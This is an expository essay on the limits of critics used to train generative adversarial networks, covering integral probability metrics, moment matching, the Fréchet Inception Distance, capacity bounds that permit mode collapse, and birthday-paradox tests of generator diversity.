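# What feature-matching critics miss in adversarially trained generators, and what follows for learned overseers

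## How a critic compares generated data with real data

A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as photographs or sentences, and produces new ones of the same kind. One way to train this program, the *generator*, is to have a second program, the *critic*, score its output, and to adjust the generator until the scores are good. The critic can be a neural network or simply a formula for the distance between two sets of images. Developers use learned scores in much the same way to train language models to give answers that people would rate highly.

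A generator learns only from differences that change the critic's score. A *blind direction* of the critic is a change in the generator's output that leaves the score the same or improves it, although the output is no better or is worse. A critic's blind directions depend on what it computes from each sample and how it uses the results.

### The adversarial game

The best-known design is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. Here the critic is a neural network that trains alongside the generator, and its name is the *discriminator*. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$ and turns it into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$, real or generated, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. Goodfellow and colleagues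 compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side improving until the fakes pass for genuine notes. The two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{real}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples values near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated samples values near 0. Training alternates between the two networks: a step or a few steps that adjust $D$ to raise the sum, then one step that adjusts $G$ to lower it. (In practice the generator often maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead. Early in training the discriminator rejects everything with near certainty, and the original formula then gives the generator almost no signal about which way to move.)

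Suppose the discriminator could be any function whatever. For a fixed generator, the best choice is then

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

where the two $p$'s are the probability densities of real and generated data. Putting $D^*$ back into the objective turns it into $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. That divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. So the generator's best outcome is to reproduce the real distribution exactly, at which point the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere.

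The proof assumes that the discriminator can compute any function, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their result holds in the limit of unlimited capacity. A real discriminator has a fixed size, and gradient steps on a finite dataset determine its weights. To work out what it will miss, we need a way to write down what a limited critic can compute.

### Distances defined by a class of functions

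Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a set of functions, each of which turns a sample into a number. The *integral probability metric* for $\mathcal{F}$ is the largest gap in average value that any function in the set can find between real and generated data:

$$d_{\mathcal{F}} = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left| \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}} f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}} f(x) \right|$$

(The "sup" is the maximum, or the value that the gaps approach if no single function attains it.) This definition is closely related to a discriminator's task. If a classifier has a loss of $-f(x)$ on each real sample and $+f(x)$ on each generated one, its average loss is minus the gap, so the lowest loss it can reach with functions from $\mathcal{F}$ is minus the distance. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues proved this equivalence in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (2009). A small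 distance means that no classifier restricted to $\mathcal{F}$ does well.

The result depends on $\mathcal{F}$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains all functions with values between −1 and 1, the result is the total variation distance, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. But this distance is nearly useless for training, because nobody can search over all functions or estimate the distance reliably from samples.

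Another choice is the set of functions whose slope never exceeds 1, so that $|f(x) - f(y)|$ is at most the distance between $x$ and $y$. This gives the *Wasserstein distance*. Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved that it equals the least total effort needed to move one distribution's mass onto the other's, where effort is mass times distance travelled. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) made it a training objective for generators. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates its advantage with an example in which all the real data sit at one point and all the generated data at another, a distance $t$ away. The Wasserstein distance is $t$, so it shrinks smoothly as the generated data approach the real data. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum for every $t$ except zero, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the generated data.

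The limit on slope improves the training signal, but it does not let the critic tell more distributions apart. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) points out that the limit removes functions from $\mathcal{F}$. A neural network critic also searches only a small part of the slope-limited functions and is not guaranteed to find the best one.

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) avoids the search altogether. It starts from a kernel $k(x, y)$, a function that scores how similar two samples are, and takes $\mathcal{F}$ to be the functions of limited size that one can build from that kernel. The maximum then has a closed form:

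$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y)$$

with $x, x'$ independent real samples and $y, y'$ independent generated ones. It is the average similarity within each group, less twice the average similarity across the groups.

The simplest critic of all has a finite list of features $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_m$. The function that computes the list from a sample is the *feature map* $\varphi$. Let $\mathcal{F}$ contain the weighted sums $w \cdot \varphi(x)$ whose weight vector $w$ has length at most 1. The gap for a given $w$ is $w$ times the difference between the average features, and it is largest when $w$ points along that difference. The distance is therefore

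$$d_{\mathcal{F}} = \left\| \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\,\varphi(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}\,\varphi(x) \right\|$$

A generator that reduces this to zero is doing *moment matching*, which means it makes the averages of the chosen features equal for real and generated data. Strictly, a moment is the average of a power of $x$, but the term is also used for other features. With some kernels, reducing the MMD to zero is also moment matching. For a polynomial kernel of degree $d$, the MMD is zero exactly when the first $d$ moments agree, as *Semi-Parametric Uncertainty Bounds for Binary Classification* (2019) notes.

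### A bell curve and a coin

Suppose the real data follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the generator outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability. Anyone who looked at ten outputs would notice that something was wrong.

If a critic uses the features $x$ and $x^2$, the distance between the real data and the coin is exactly zero, because the average of $x$ is 0 for both and the average of $x^2$ is 1 for both. More data will not change that. The third moments are also equal, at 0, but the fourth moment is 3 for the normal and 1 for the coin. The results of several critics on the same pair are given below.

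| Critic | Distance between normal and coin |
|---|---|
| Features $x$ and $x^2$ | 0 |
| MMD, kernel $(1+xy)^3$ | 0 |
| MMD, kernel $(1+xy)^4$ | 2 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$ | 0.21 |
| Wasserstein | 0.54 |
| All functions between −1 and 1 | 2 |

The rows use different scales, so only the contrast between zero and non-zero is meaningful. In the Wasserstein row, the winning function is $f(x) = \big||x| - 1\big|$, the distance from $x$ to the nearer of the coin's two values. It is always 0 on generated data and averages 0.54 on real data.

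For a generator trained against $x$ and $x^2$, the coin is a perfect solution. The gradient there is zero, so the critic doesn't push the generator towards the bell curve. The critic scores the two distributions equally, so where training ends up depends on the generator's design and starting point, or on some other pressure.

Adding $x^4$ to the list distinguishes the coin from the normal, but another distribution can still match the normal on the longer list. Suppose the generator outputs 0 with probability ⅔ and $+\sqrt{3}$ or $-\sqrt{3}$ with probability ⅙ each. Its second moment is 1, its fourth is 3, and its odd moments are all 0, the same as the normal's. Its sixth moment is 9, while the normal's is 15. One could add $x^6$ to detect this difference, then continue with higher powers.

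However many features a critic compares, two different distributions can still match on all of them. Given any $m$ features and any $m + 2$ distinct possible samples, we can assign the samples numbers $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{m+2}$, not all zero, that sum to zero and also give zero when each feature is summed over the samples with these numbers as weights. These conditions are $m + 1$ linear equations in $m + 2$ unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists. The positive numbers, rescaled to sum to 1, form one probability distribution, and the negative numbers, with their signs flipped and rescaled the same way, form another. The two distributions have no sample in common, yet every feature has the same average under both. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) proves the general version for kernels by the same split into positive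 and negative parts.

### When distance zero does mean equality

A well-chosen infinite class of functions can distinguish any two different distributions. A kernel is *characteristic* if its MMD is zero only for identical distributions. The Gaussian kernel in the table is characteristic, and the polynomial kernels are not. For kernels that depend only on the difference $x - y$, the MMD compares the frequency content of the two distributions and gives each frequency a weight. Sriperumbudur and colleagues showed that such a kernel is characteristic if and only if every band of frequencies gets some weight. A Gaussian kernel gives every frequency some weight, while the "sinc" kernel $\sin(\sigma(x-y))/(x-y)$ gives none to frequencies above a cutoff, so its MMD is zero for distributions that differ only above that cutoff.

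Zhang and colleagues found a condition on a neural critic's set of functions $\mathcal{F}$ that guarantees real and generated data have the same distribution whenever every function in $\mathcal{F}$ has the same average on both. The condition is that weighted sums of functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can come arbitrarily close to any bounded continuous function (the linear span of $\mathcal{F}$ is dense). If the averages agree for every function in $\mathcal{F}$, they also agree for these sums, and therefore for all bounded continuous functions, whose averages determine the distribution. On a closed and bounded region, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. It is easy to meet, because a single artificial neuron, $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, is enough if $w$ and $b$ can take any value and the activation function $\sigma$ is continuous and not a polynomial.

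One neuron succeeds where a million fixed features fail because $w$ and $b$ range over a continuum, so the class contains infinitely many functions. Fixing the weights leaves only a finite list of functions, and the guarantee no longer holds. A *frozen critic*, whose features stay the same while the generator trains against it, always has this limitation. An *adaptive critic*, which developers keep retraining on the generator's current output, may find a function that distinguishes that output from real data, although at any given moment it too is only one function.

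Even for a rich class, the guarantee applies only when the distance is exactly zero, and training reaches only small values. Zhang and colleagues bounded a standard distance between the distributions by the single-neuron distance raised to the power $2/(d+3)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and the activation is the common rectified linear unit. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so a single-neuron distance of 0.01 becomes $0.01^{2/3075}$, about 0.997, which rules out almost nothing. This is an upper bound, so the true distance may be smaller, but Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a critic with few parameters can give a near-zero distance between very different distributions.

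### Feature matching and the Fréchet distance

Moment matching entered GAN training as a remedy for instability. A generator that chases the discriminator's latest verdict can overfit to it, and the two networks then circle each other without settling. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed *feature matching*. They took the activations $\mathbf{f}(x)$ of a middle layer of the discriminator as features and trained the generator to minimise

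$$\left\| \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\,\mathbf{f}(x) - \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbf{f}(G(z)) \right\|_2^2$$

The discriminator still trains in the usual way, so its features keep shifting towards whatever currently separates real from generated data. This process has a fixed point where the generator matches the real distribution exactly. Salimans and colleagues said they had no guarantee of reaching it, and *MCGAN* (2024) still lists the missing guarantee as a weakness of the method.

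In the experiments, feature matching worked very well for training a classifier from few labelled examples, but the handwritten digits that the same generator produced were easy to tell from real ones. Matching the average features evidently helped the classifier without making the digits convincing.

A year later the same idea became the standard yardstick for image generators. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, started from the fact that two distributions are equal only if the averages of a whole basis of functions agree. Then, "for practical reasons", they kept the first two moments. They passed images through Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs by the objects in them, and recorded the 2,048 numbers in its last pooling layer. The *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) compares the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$ of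 those numbers for generated images with the mean $m_w$ and covariance $C_w$ for real ones:

$$d^2 = \|m - m_w\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two average feature vectors. It grows when generated images have, on average, too much or too little of some feature. The second term compares spread. The trace, $\text{Tr}$, adds up the diagonal of a matrix, so $\text{Tr}(C)$ and $\text{Tr}(C_w)$ are the total variances of the two groups, and the last part subtracts what their covariances share. With a single feature, the second term reduces to $(\sigma - \sigma_w)^2$, the squared difference of the standard deviations. With many features, it also depends on whether the features vary together in the same way in both groups. If the features followed Gaussian distributions, as Heusel and colleagues assumed, the formula would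 be an exact squared transport distance between them (a variant of Wasserstein that squares the distance travelled), and the means and covariances would describe the distributions completely.

FID is thus moment matching with a long but finite list of 2,048 means and about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances. For the bell curve and the coin, with $x$ itself as the only feature, the formula gives $0 + (1-1)^2 = 0$.

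Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, or by mixing in unrelated pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage, which is good evidence that it detects common faults. But they did not use an optimiser to search for faults that FID does not detect. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that the best generators now get lower FIDs than real held-out photographs do, although the generated images can still be distinguished from photographs.

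### Where blindness comes from

A critic may miss a difference because it lacks the relevant feature. Inception's training favoured features that separate categories of object, so a detail that doesn't help separate them may not affect the 2,048 numbers. In that case, no later calculation on those numbers can recover it. The missing feature can also belong to a group of samples. Salimans and colleagues noticed that an ordinary discriminator processes one example at a time, so it cannot detect that a generator's outputs are all alike. They gave it an extra input that measures how close each sample is to the others in its batch, a method they called minibatch discrimination. Human judges distinguished digits generated with this method from real ones 52.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

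A critic may instead compute a feature that distinguishes generated data from real data, but produce a score that doesn't reflect the difference. Suppose one of Inception's features took just two values on generated images and followed a bell curve on real ones, with the same mean and variance. That feature would identify nearly every fake, but FID would not change, because it uses only means and covariances. This failure is easier to detect, because an investigator can train a new classifier on the stored features. If the classifier separates real from generated images, the features contained the information. If the features lack the information, this test fails too, and the investigator needs a *held-out critic*, one that uses different features and played no part in the training.

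The remaining cause is a shortage of samples. A critic that uses $x^4$ can in principle tell the normal distribution from the coin, since the average of $x^4$ is 3 for the first and 1 for the second. But $x^4$ varies so much under the normal distribution that with 24 real samples the standard error of its average is 2, as large as the gap. Reducing the error to 0.4 takes about 600 samples. For a Gaussian kernel, the number of samples needed has no upper limit, because Sriperumbudur and colleagues showed that clearly different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD if they differ only at high enough frequencies. FID also needs many samples. Reliably estimating a covariance matrix with 2,048 rows takes far more than 2,048 images, and Heusel and colleagues used 50,000.

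Collecting more data helps only with this last problem, and a richer critic makes it worse. In principle, the Wasserstein distance has no blind directions. But Arora and colleagues showed that, in high dimensions, a sample of any feasible size from a Gaussian whose points typically have length 1 remains at a Wasserstein distance of at least 1.1 from that same Gaussian. An estimate from samples therefore cannot confirm a match even when the match is perfect. For a neural critic with $p$ parameters, a number of samples roughly proportional to $p \log p$ is enough to estimate its distance to a fixed accuracy. This is possible because the critic's class of functions is small, but a small class also fails to distinguish some different distributions.

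## A generator with too few distinct outputs

When a generator keeps producing the same limited set of images, its output differs greatly from the real data, but a critic of limited size can miss the difference. Arora and colleagues calculated how many distinct images are enough for a neural critic to miss it. The number depends on how many parameters the critic has, not on how varied the real data are.

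### Samples that pass for the whole distribution

Take a network architecture with $p$ adjustable parameters and an output between 0 and 1. Write $D_v$ for the network with parameter list $v$. The *neural net distance* is the integral probability metric for the functions this architecture can compute:

$$d_{NN}(\mu, \nu) = \sup_{v} \left| \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu} D_v(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \nu} D_v(x) \right|$$

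(A more general version applies a concave function to the critic's output before averaging. With the logarithm it becomes the original GAN objective, up to a constant.)

Let $\mu$ be the real distribution. Draw $m$ samples from it, and let $\hat\mu$ be the uniform distribution over those samples. A generator that produces $\hat\mu$ has at most $m$ distinct outputs. Arora and colleagues proved that if $m$ is about $p/\varepsilon^2$, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, then $d_{NN}(\mu, \hat\mu)$ is almost certainly at most $\varepsilon$. The derivation below uses their argument with simple constants filled in.

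Start with one critic, whose parameters $v$ we fix before drawing the samples. Its average over the $m$ samples works like an opinion poll, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading poll:

$$P\left( \left| \tfrac{1}{m}\textstyle\sum_i D_v(x_i) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu} D_v(x) \right| > \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \right) \le 2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 10,000 samples, the right-hand side is about $4 \times 10^{-22}$, so ten thousand images would easily be enough to pass any critic chosen in advance. But a discriminator's parameters $v$ adapt to the generator's output, so the bound has to hold for all values of $v$ at once, and there are infinitely many.

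A finite cover solves this. Suppose $v$ lies in a ball of radius 1, and moving $v$ by some distance changes the critic's output on any image by at most $L$ times that distance. Choose a finite set of parameter settings such that every $v$ in the ball is within $\varepsilon/4L$ of one of them. Replacing $v$ with its nearest neighbour in the set changes the critic's average on real data and its average on the samples by at most $\varepsilon/4$ each, so the gap between them changes by at most $\varepsilon/2$. A set of $(9L/\varepsilon)^p$ settings is large enough if $L \geq \varepsilon$.

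Now add up the chances of a misleading poll over the whole set. This is the union bound, and it gives a total of at most

$$\left(\frac{9L}{\varepsilon}\right)^p \cdot 2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$$

The number of critics grows exponentially with $p$, but the chance of failure for each one shrinks exponentially with $m$. The total falls below $e^{-p}$ once

$$m \ge \frac{2p}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{9L}{\varepsilon} + 2\right)$$

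At that point every critic in the finite set almost certainly has a gap of at most $\varepsilon/2$, so every critic with this architecture has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$. The constant $L$ may grow exponentially with the number of layers, but the result depends only on its logarithm.

The bound holds for all parameter settings at once, including any that further training would find. An adaptive critic therefore has no advantage over a frozen one here unless the developers also make it larger.

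### Why more real images do not help

More real images would not help the discriminator detect a lack of variety, because the calculation above already compares $\hat\mu$ with the real distribution itself, which is equivalent to having unlimited real data. The limit comes from the number of functions that the discriminator's $p$ parameters can express.

Checking for copied images doesn't help either, because copying is a separate fault and a generator can have either one without the other. Arora and Zhang (2017) pointed out in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* that the $m$ outputs can be samples from the real distribution that aren't in the training set. A search for each output's nearest neighbour among the training images would then find nothing suspicious.

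### Stronger distances reward copying

Arora and colleagues showed that replacing the neural critic with a distance that is zero only for identical distributions fails in the opposite way, because the distance can be large even between a distribution and a sample from it. Their example is the Gaussian $\mu$ mentioned earlier, whose points have length about 1. If $\hat\mu$ is a sample of $m$ points from $\mu$, the Wasserstein distance between them is at least 1.1 unless $m$ is exponentially large in the number of dimensions $d$, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$, its maximum, for any $m$.

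The proof uses the fact that two independent points from this Gaussian are nearly at right angles when $d$ is large, so they lie about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart. The chance that a new point falls within 1.2 of any of the $m$ samples is at most $m$ times a number that shrinks exponentially with $d$, so nearly all the mass must travel at least 1.2 to reach a sample. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the function that is 1 on the $m$ sample points and 0 everywhere else separates the two distributions perfectly, because a continuous distribution hits those points with probability zero. Blurring the points with a little Gaussian noise doesn't fix this, because the divergence between two blurred sample sets from the same Gaussian stays within $1/m$ of its maximum.

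Suppose two generators are trained on the same $m$ images, with $m$ above the threshold from the derivation. One matches the real distribution exactly and the other copies the training images. For Gaussian data, the distances are as follows.

| Generator | Wasserstein distance, measured on samples | Neural net distance, measured on samples | True Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the real distribution | at least 1.1 | near 0 | 0 |
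| Copies the training images | near 0 | near 0 | at least 1.1 |

Measured on samples, the Wasserstein distance ranks the copier first. The neural net distance can't separate the two.

Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, argued that the neural critic's weakness is "in fact an advantage". Suppose the generator reaches the true distribution partway through training. An ideal Wasserstein critic would measure a large gap between the generator's output and the training images, and would push the generator towards copying them. A small neural critic measures almost no gap, so it gives the generator little push towards copying.

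They made this precise in a simplified model. A probability density, adjusted directly, takes the place of the generator network, and the critic is a weighted sum of random neurons in which only the weights train. If the critic is always at its optimum, the density's loss is a squared maximum mean discrepancy. After training for time $t$ on $n$ images, the distance from the truth (the variant of Wasserstein that squares distances) is at most

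$$\sqrt{d}\left(\frac{A}{\sqrt{t}} + \frac{B\,t}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $A$ measures how far the starting density is from the target and $B$ grows only like $\sqrt{\log d}$. The first term shrinks as training approaches the target. The second grows as the accidents of the particular sample leak in. If training stops at a time proportional to $(n/\log d)^{1/3}$, the error falls like $(\log d / n)^{1/6}$. Halving the error then takes 64 times as many images, whatever the number of pixels. With no assumptions about the target, the error of any method falls no faster than about $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many.

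Without early stopping, the density in this model converges to the training sample itself. The critic becomes dangerous as it approaches the ideal Wasserstein critic, and *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective* also shows that this takes training time of at least order $n^{1-2/d}$, nearly proportional to the number of images $n$. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero and Sclocchi (2025) found a similar delay in diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and have no critic. The time at which these models begin copying is proportional to the size of the dataset.

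Yang and E give a good reason against using a stronger critic, at least when the goal is to prevent copying. But their model has no generator network, so it doesn't show whether a real generator would converge to too few distinct outputs.

### What the bound allows

For a critic with ten million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ratio $p/\varepsilon^2$ is a billion. The constants and logarithm in the derivation raise it to 13 billion if $L = 1$, and to 41 billion if $L$ is a million. At this $\varepsilon$, the best such critic would be right at most 55% of the time when sorting an even mix of real and generated images.

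A billion images is far more than the roughly 200,000 in CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity photographs, but it may still be few compared with the real distribution. Arora and colleagues noted that the number of separate peaks in a distribution can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The theorem shows only that such a generator would satisfy the critic, not that training would produce one. Nobody would build the generator in the proof. Storing a billion colour images of 32 by 32 pixels takes about three trillion numbers, whereas StyleGAN2, a well-known generator of faces, has 25 million parameters, according to *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025).

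Arora and colleagues also proved that training could in principle stop at an approximate equilibrium where the critic can't tell real images from generated ones. The critic outputs ½ for every image, and neither network can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing. But the generator in this proof combines about $p/\varepsilon^2$ smaller networks, and merging them into one network takes on the order of $p^2/\varepsilon^2$ parameters, which is $10^{16}$ in the running example.

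So the bound permits collapse without predicting it. To find out whether real generators collapse, somebody had to count their outputs.

### Counting outputs by looking for repeats

Unlike an ordinary discriminator, a person can compare the images in a batch and notice repeats, and the batch doesn't have to be large. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. If a generator has $N$ equally likely outputs, the chance of at least one repeat in a batch of $s$ images is about

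$$1 - e^{-s^2/2N}$$

which reaches one half at $s \approx 1.18\sqrt{N}$. For a billion outputs, that is a batch of about 37,000.

Arora and Zhang based a test on this. They generated a batch of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, checked those pairs by eye for duplicates, and repeated the procedure with new batches. If batches of size $s$ contained duplicates at least half the time, they estimated the number of distinct outputs at roughly $s^2$.

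Arora and Zhang tested three generators on CelebA. DCGAN is a standard convolutional GAN. MIX+DCGAN, which Arora and colleagues proposed after being inspired by the equilibrium theorem, trains a mixture of generators and discriminators, three of each in this test. ALI adds an encoder, a network that maps images back to the random numbers that might have produced them. Arora and Zhang also tested a Stacked GAN on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories of 6,000 images each. That generator takes the category as an input, so they tested each category separately.

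| Generator and subject | Batch size at which duplicates became likely | Batch size squared |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| MIX+DCGAN, faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, automobiles and frogs | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN, cats and trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Stacked GAN, horses | 200 | 40,000 |
| Stacked GAN, dogs | 300 | 90,000 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships | 500 | 250,000 |

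DCGAN could thus generate fewer distinct faces than its training set contained, and the Stacked GAN could generate fewer distinct frogs than the 6,000 in CIFAR-10. For both generators, the duplicates Arora and Zhang found were visibly different from the nearest training images, so the generators had not simply copied their training data.

Squaring the batch size slightly overstates the count. The formula above, which assumes equally likely outputs, gives 115,000 faces for DCGAN. Arora and Zhang also reported that batches of 640 contained duplicates 90% of the time, which gives 89,000 by the same formula. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the formula fits.

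The calculation assumes that outputs are about equally likely, and it is sensitive to exceptions. If a generator produced one particular face 0.42% of the time and never repeated any other, half of all batches of 400 would contain a duplicate. An investigator could spot this because every duplicate pair would show the same face. Arora and Zhang regard such an uneven distribution as a failure in its own right. That seems fair, but it is a different failure from having only 160,000 faces in total.

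The test also depends on what counts as a duplicate. A generator's random input varies continuously, so two outputs are practically never identical in every pixel, and a person has to judge whether they are similar enough. The program that picks candidate pairs may miss some. It compared pixels directly for faces and the features of an image classifier for CIFAR-10. Missed pairs make the generator look more varied than it is, so Arora and Zhang treat their estimates as upper limits, although a lenient human judge would make it look less varied than it is.

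The test does not work on blurred images. Arora and Zhang tried it on faces from a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generator that trains without a discriminator, but the eyes and hair were too indistinct for them to tell whether two faces matched. Their trial on bedroom images was also inconclusive. The most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 outputs. The most similar pairs of clean images did not look alike.

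### An encoder does not guarantee variety

ALI's million faces gave reason to hope that an encoder prevents collapse. In ALI and the closely related BiGAN, the discriminator receives an image together with a code. A real pair consists of a photograph $x$ and the encoder's output $E(x)$. A generated pair consists of the generator's output $G(z)$ and its random input $z$. To fool the discriminator, the generator and encoder must make the two kinds of pair look alike. One would expect this to force the codes to describe the images, making it hard for a generator to reuse one picture for many codes.

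Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2017), in *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures*, proved that the objective does not enforce this. They assumed that real images contain a little random noise, say in every hundredth pixel, where nobody would notice it. Their encoder outputs those pixels as the code. Their generator stores $m$ pictures and divides the space of codes into $m$ equally likely regions, one for each picture. Given a code $z$, it takes the picture assigned to $z$'s region and writes $z$ into the noise pixels.

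In both real and generated pairs, the code now matches the noise pixels exactly. The only difference is that in a generated pair, the region the code falls in determines the picture. With $m$ around $p/\varepsilon^2$, again up to logarithms, no discriminator with $p$ parameters can use this to distinguish the two kinds of pair by more than $\varepsilon$, even though the codes are pure noise and the generator has only $m$ underlying pictures.

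The earlier proof did not extend to this case because it needed only a random set of images, while this case also required constructing an encoder. The encoder had to be smaller than the discriminator, or the result would not have covered discriminators that could compute the encoder themselves. An encoder that just reads off pixels meets this requirement, since it is about as small as an encoder can be.

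Like the original theorem, this one shows that a bad solution exists but not whether training reaches it. ALI produced more varied faces than DCGAN with a discriminator of roughly the same size. ALI's objective does not explain the improvement, so it must come from how training proceeds.

### Whether the critic's size is to blame

Arora and Zhang tested whether a generator's variety depends directly on the discriminator's size. They trained DCGANs with eight discriminator widths, from 16 to 128 channels in the first layer, and kept everything else the same. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's parameter count, then levelled off. One would expect this pattern if the generator were exploiting the limit in the theorem, although Arora and Zhang called the test crude.

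If a generator has $m$ outputs and the discriminator has $p$ parameters, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most about $\sqrt{p/m}$. Since the gap can never exceed 1, this guarantee is informative only when there are more outputs than parameters. DCGAN had about 160,000 distinct faces, while a discriminator in the middle of Arora and Zhang's range has over a million parameters (assuming filters of at least 3 by 3 pixels). The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that 160,000 faces would pass a discriminator that large. Quite possibly, the discriminator had enough parameters to recognise them and training failed to find the right values.

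*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, Ma and Risteski, 2019) reached a similar view through theory. The collapsed distribution in Arora and colleagues' proof is a list of stored points. If the generator's architecture cannot produce such a list, the critic doesn't need to detect it. Bai and colleagues therefore asked for a critic that is strong against one class of generators. For every generator in that class, the critic's distance must be small only when the Wasserstein distance is also small.

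The critic with features $x$ and $x^2$ could not tell the bell curve from the coin. But if the generator can produce only normal distributions, the same critic can tell any two of them apart, because the mean and variance determine a normal distribution completely. Bai and colleagues proved a similar result for every exponential family, a group of distributions that includes the normal, under mild conditions on the family's curvature. For normal distributions in $d$ dimensions, single rectified linear neurons are enough, and the distance they define understates the Wasserstein distance by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{d}$ when the spread is the same in every direction.

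They then studied neural generators whose layers are all invertible. A network with up to two more layers than such a generator can compute the logarithm of the ratio between any two output densities the generator can produce. The distance defined by a class of these critic networks is at least a constant times the squared Wasserstein distance, and the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the dimension. The generator's output distribution can have exponentially many peaks, and a small distance guarantees that nearly all of them are present. A weaker version holds when the generator's random input has fewer dimensions than its output, as is usual for images, provided that different inputs always give different outputs.

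These results avoid the dilemma between weak and strong critics, but they assume that the generator could produce the real distribution and that its layers meet conditions that practical image generators may not meet. Some restriction on the generator is unavoidable, since an arbitrary network could probably produce output that no efficient critic can distinguish from random.

In small experiments, Bai and colleagues trained GANs on points along a circle and a spiral, with ordinary networks as critics. The neural net distance, which they measured by training a new critic from scratch, rose and fell with the Wasserstein distance. They observed that a well-trained new critic can often tell a GAN's images from real ones, so the generator has not brought the distance near zero. They conjectured that the lack of variety in practice is caused more by poor optimisation than by too few samples or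 too little capacity.

Huang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for that conjecture. They used StackedMNIST, in which each image combines three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. They compared two losses using one small network design for the generator and discriminator. The standard loss scores real and generated images separately, while the relativistic loss uses the difference between a generated image's score and a real one's, $D(G(z)) - D(x)$. Both runs used the same penalties on the discriminator's slope because training diverged without them.

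The generator produced 693 of the 1,000 combinations under the standard loss and all 1,000 under the relativistic loss. The discriminator had the same capacity in both runs, so capacity cannot explain the 307 combinations missing under the standard loss.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the discriminator draws its boundary. Under the standard loss, one boundary may separate all real images from all generated ones, and the generator can succeed by moving its outputs just past the nearest part of it. Comparing generated images with individual real ones keeps a boundary near each real image, so a generator that skips some combinations still has a direction in which to improve. In an older generator, a batch statistic related to the minibatch discrimination of Salimans and colleagues had achieved much less, raising the count from 857 to 881. The test is small, with only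 a thousand combinations, and it doesn't measure variety within each one.

### Variety in newer generators

Image generators have become far more varied since 2017. *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models* (Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross, 2023) reports a test in which a version of StyleGAN2 generated 50,000 faces and a face-recognition network was used to find the most similar pairs. Even the most similar pairs did not appear to show the same person. 50,000 faces form 1.25 billion pairs, so a generator with a million equally likely faces would have produced over a thousand duplicates. A generator would need about 400 million equally likely faces to have even a 5% chance of producing no duplicates, which is 2,500 times the estimate for DCGAN.

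That is still below what the theorem allows. StyleGAN2's discriminator has 24 million parameters, for which $p/\varepsilon^2$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is 2.4 billion. Nobody has counted distinct outputs precisely enough to tell whether such a generator produces about that many or far more.

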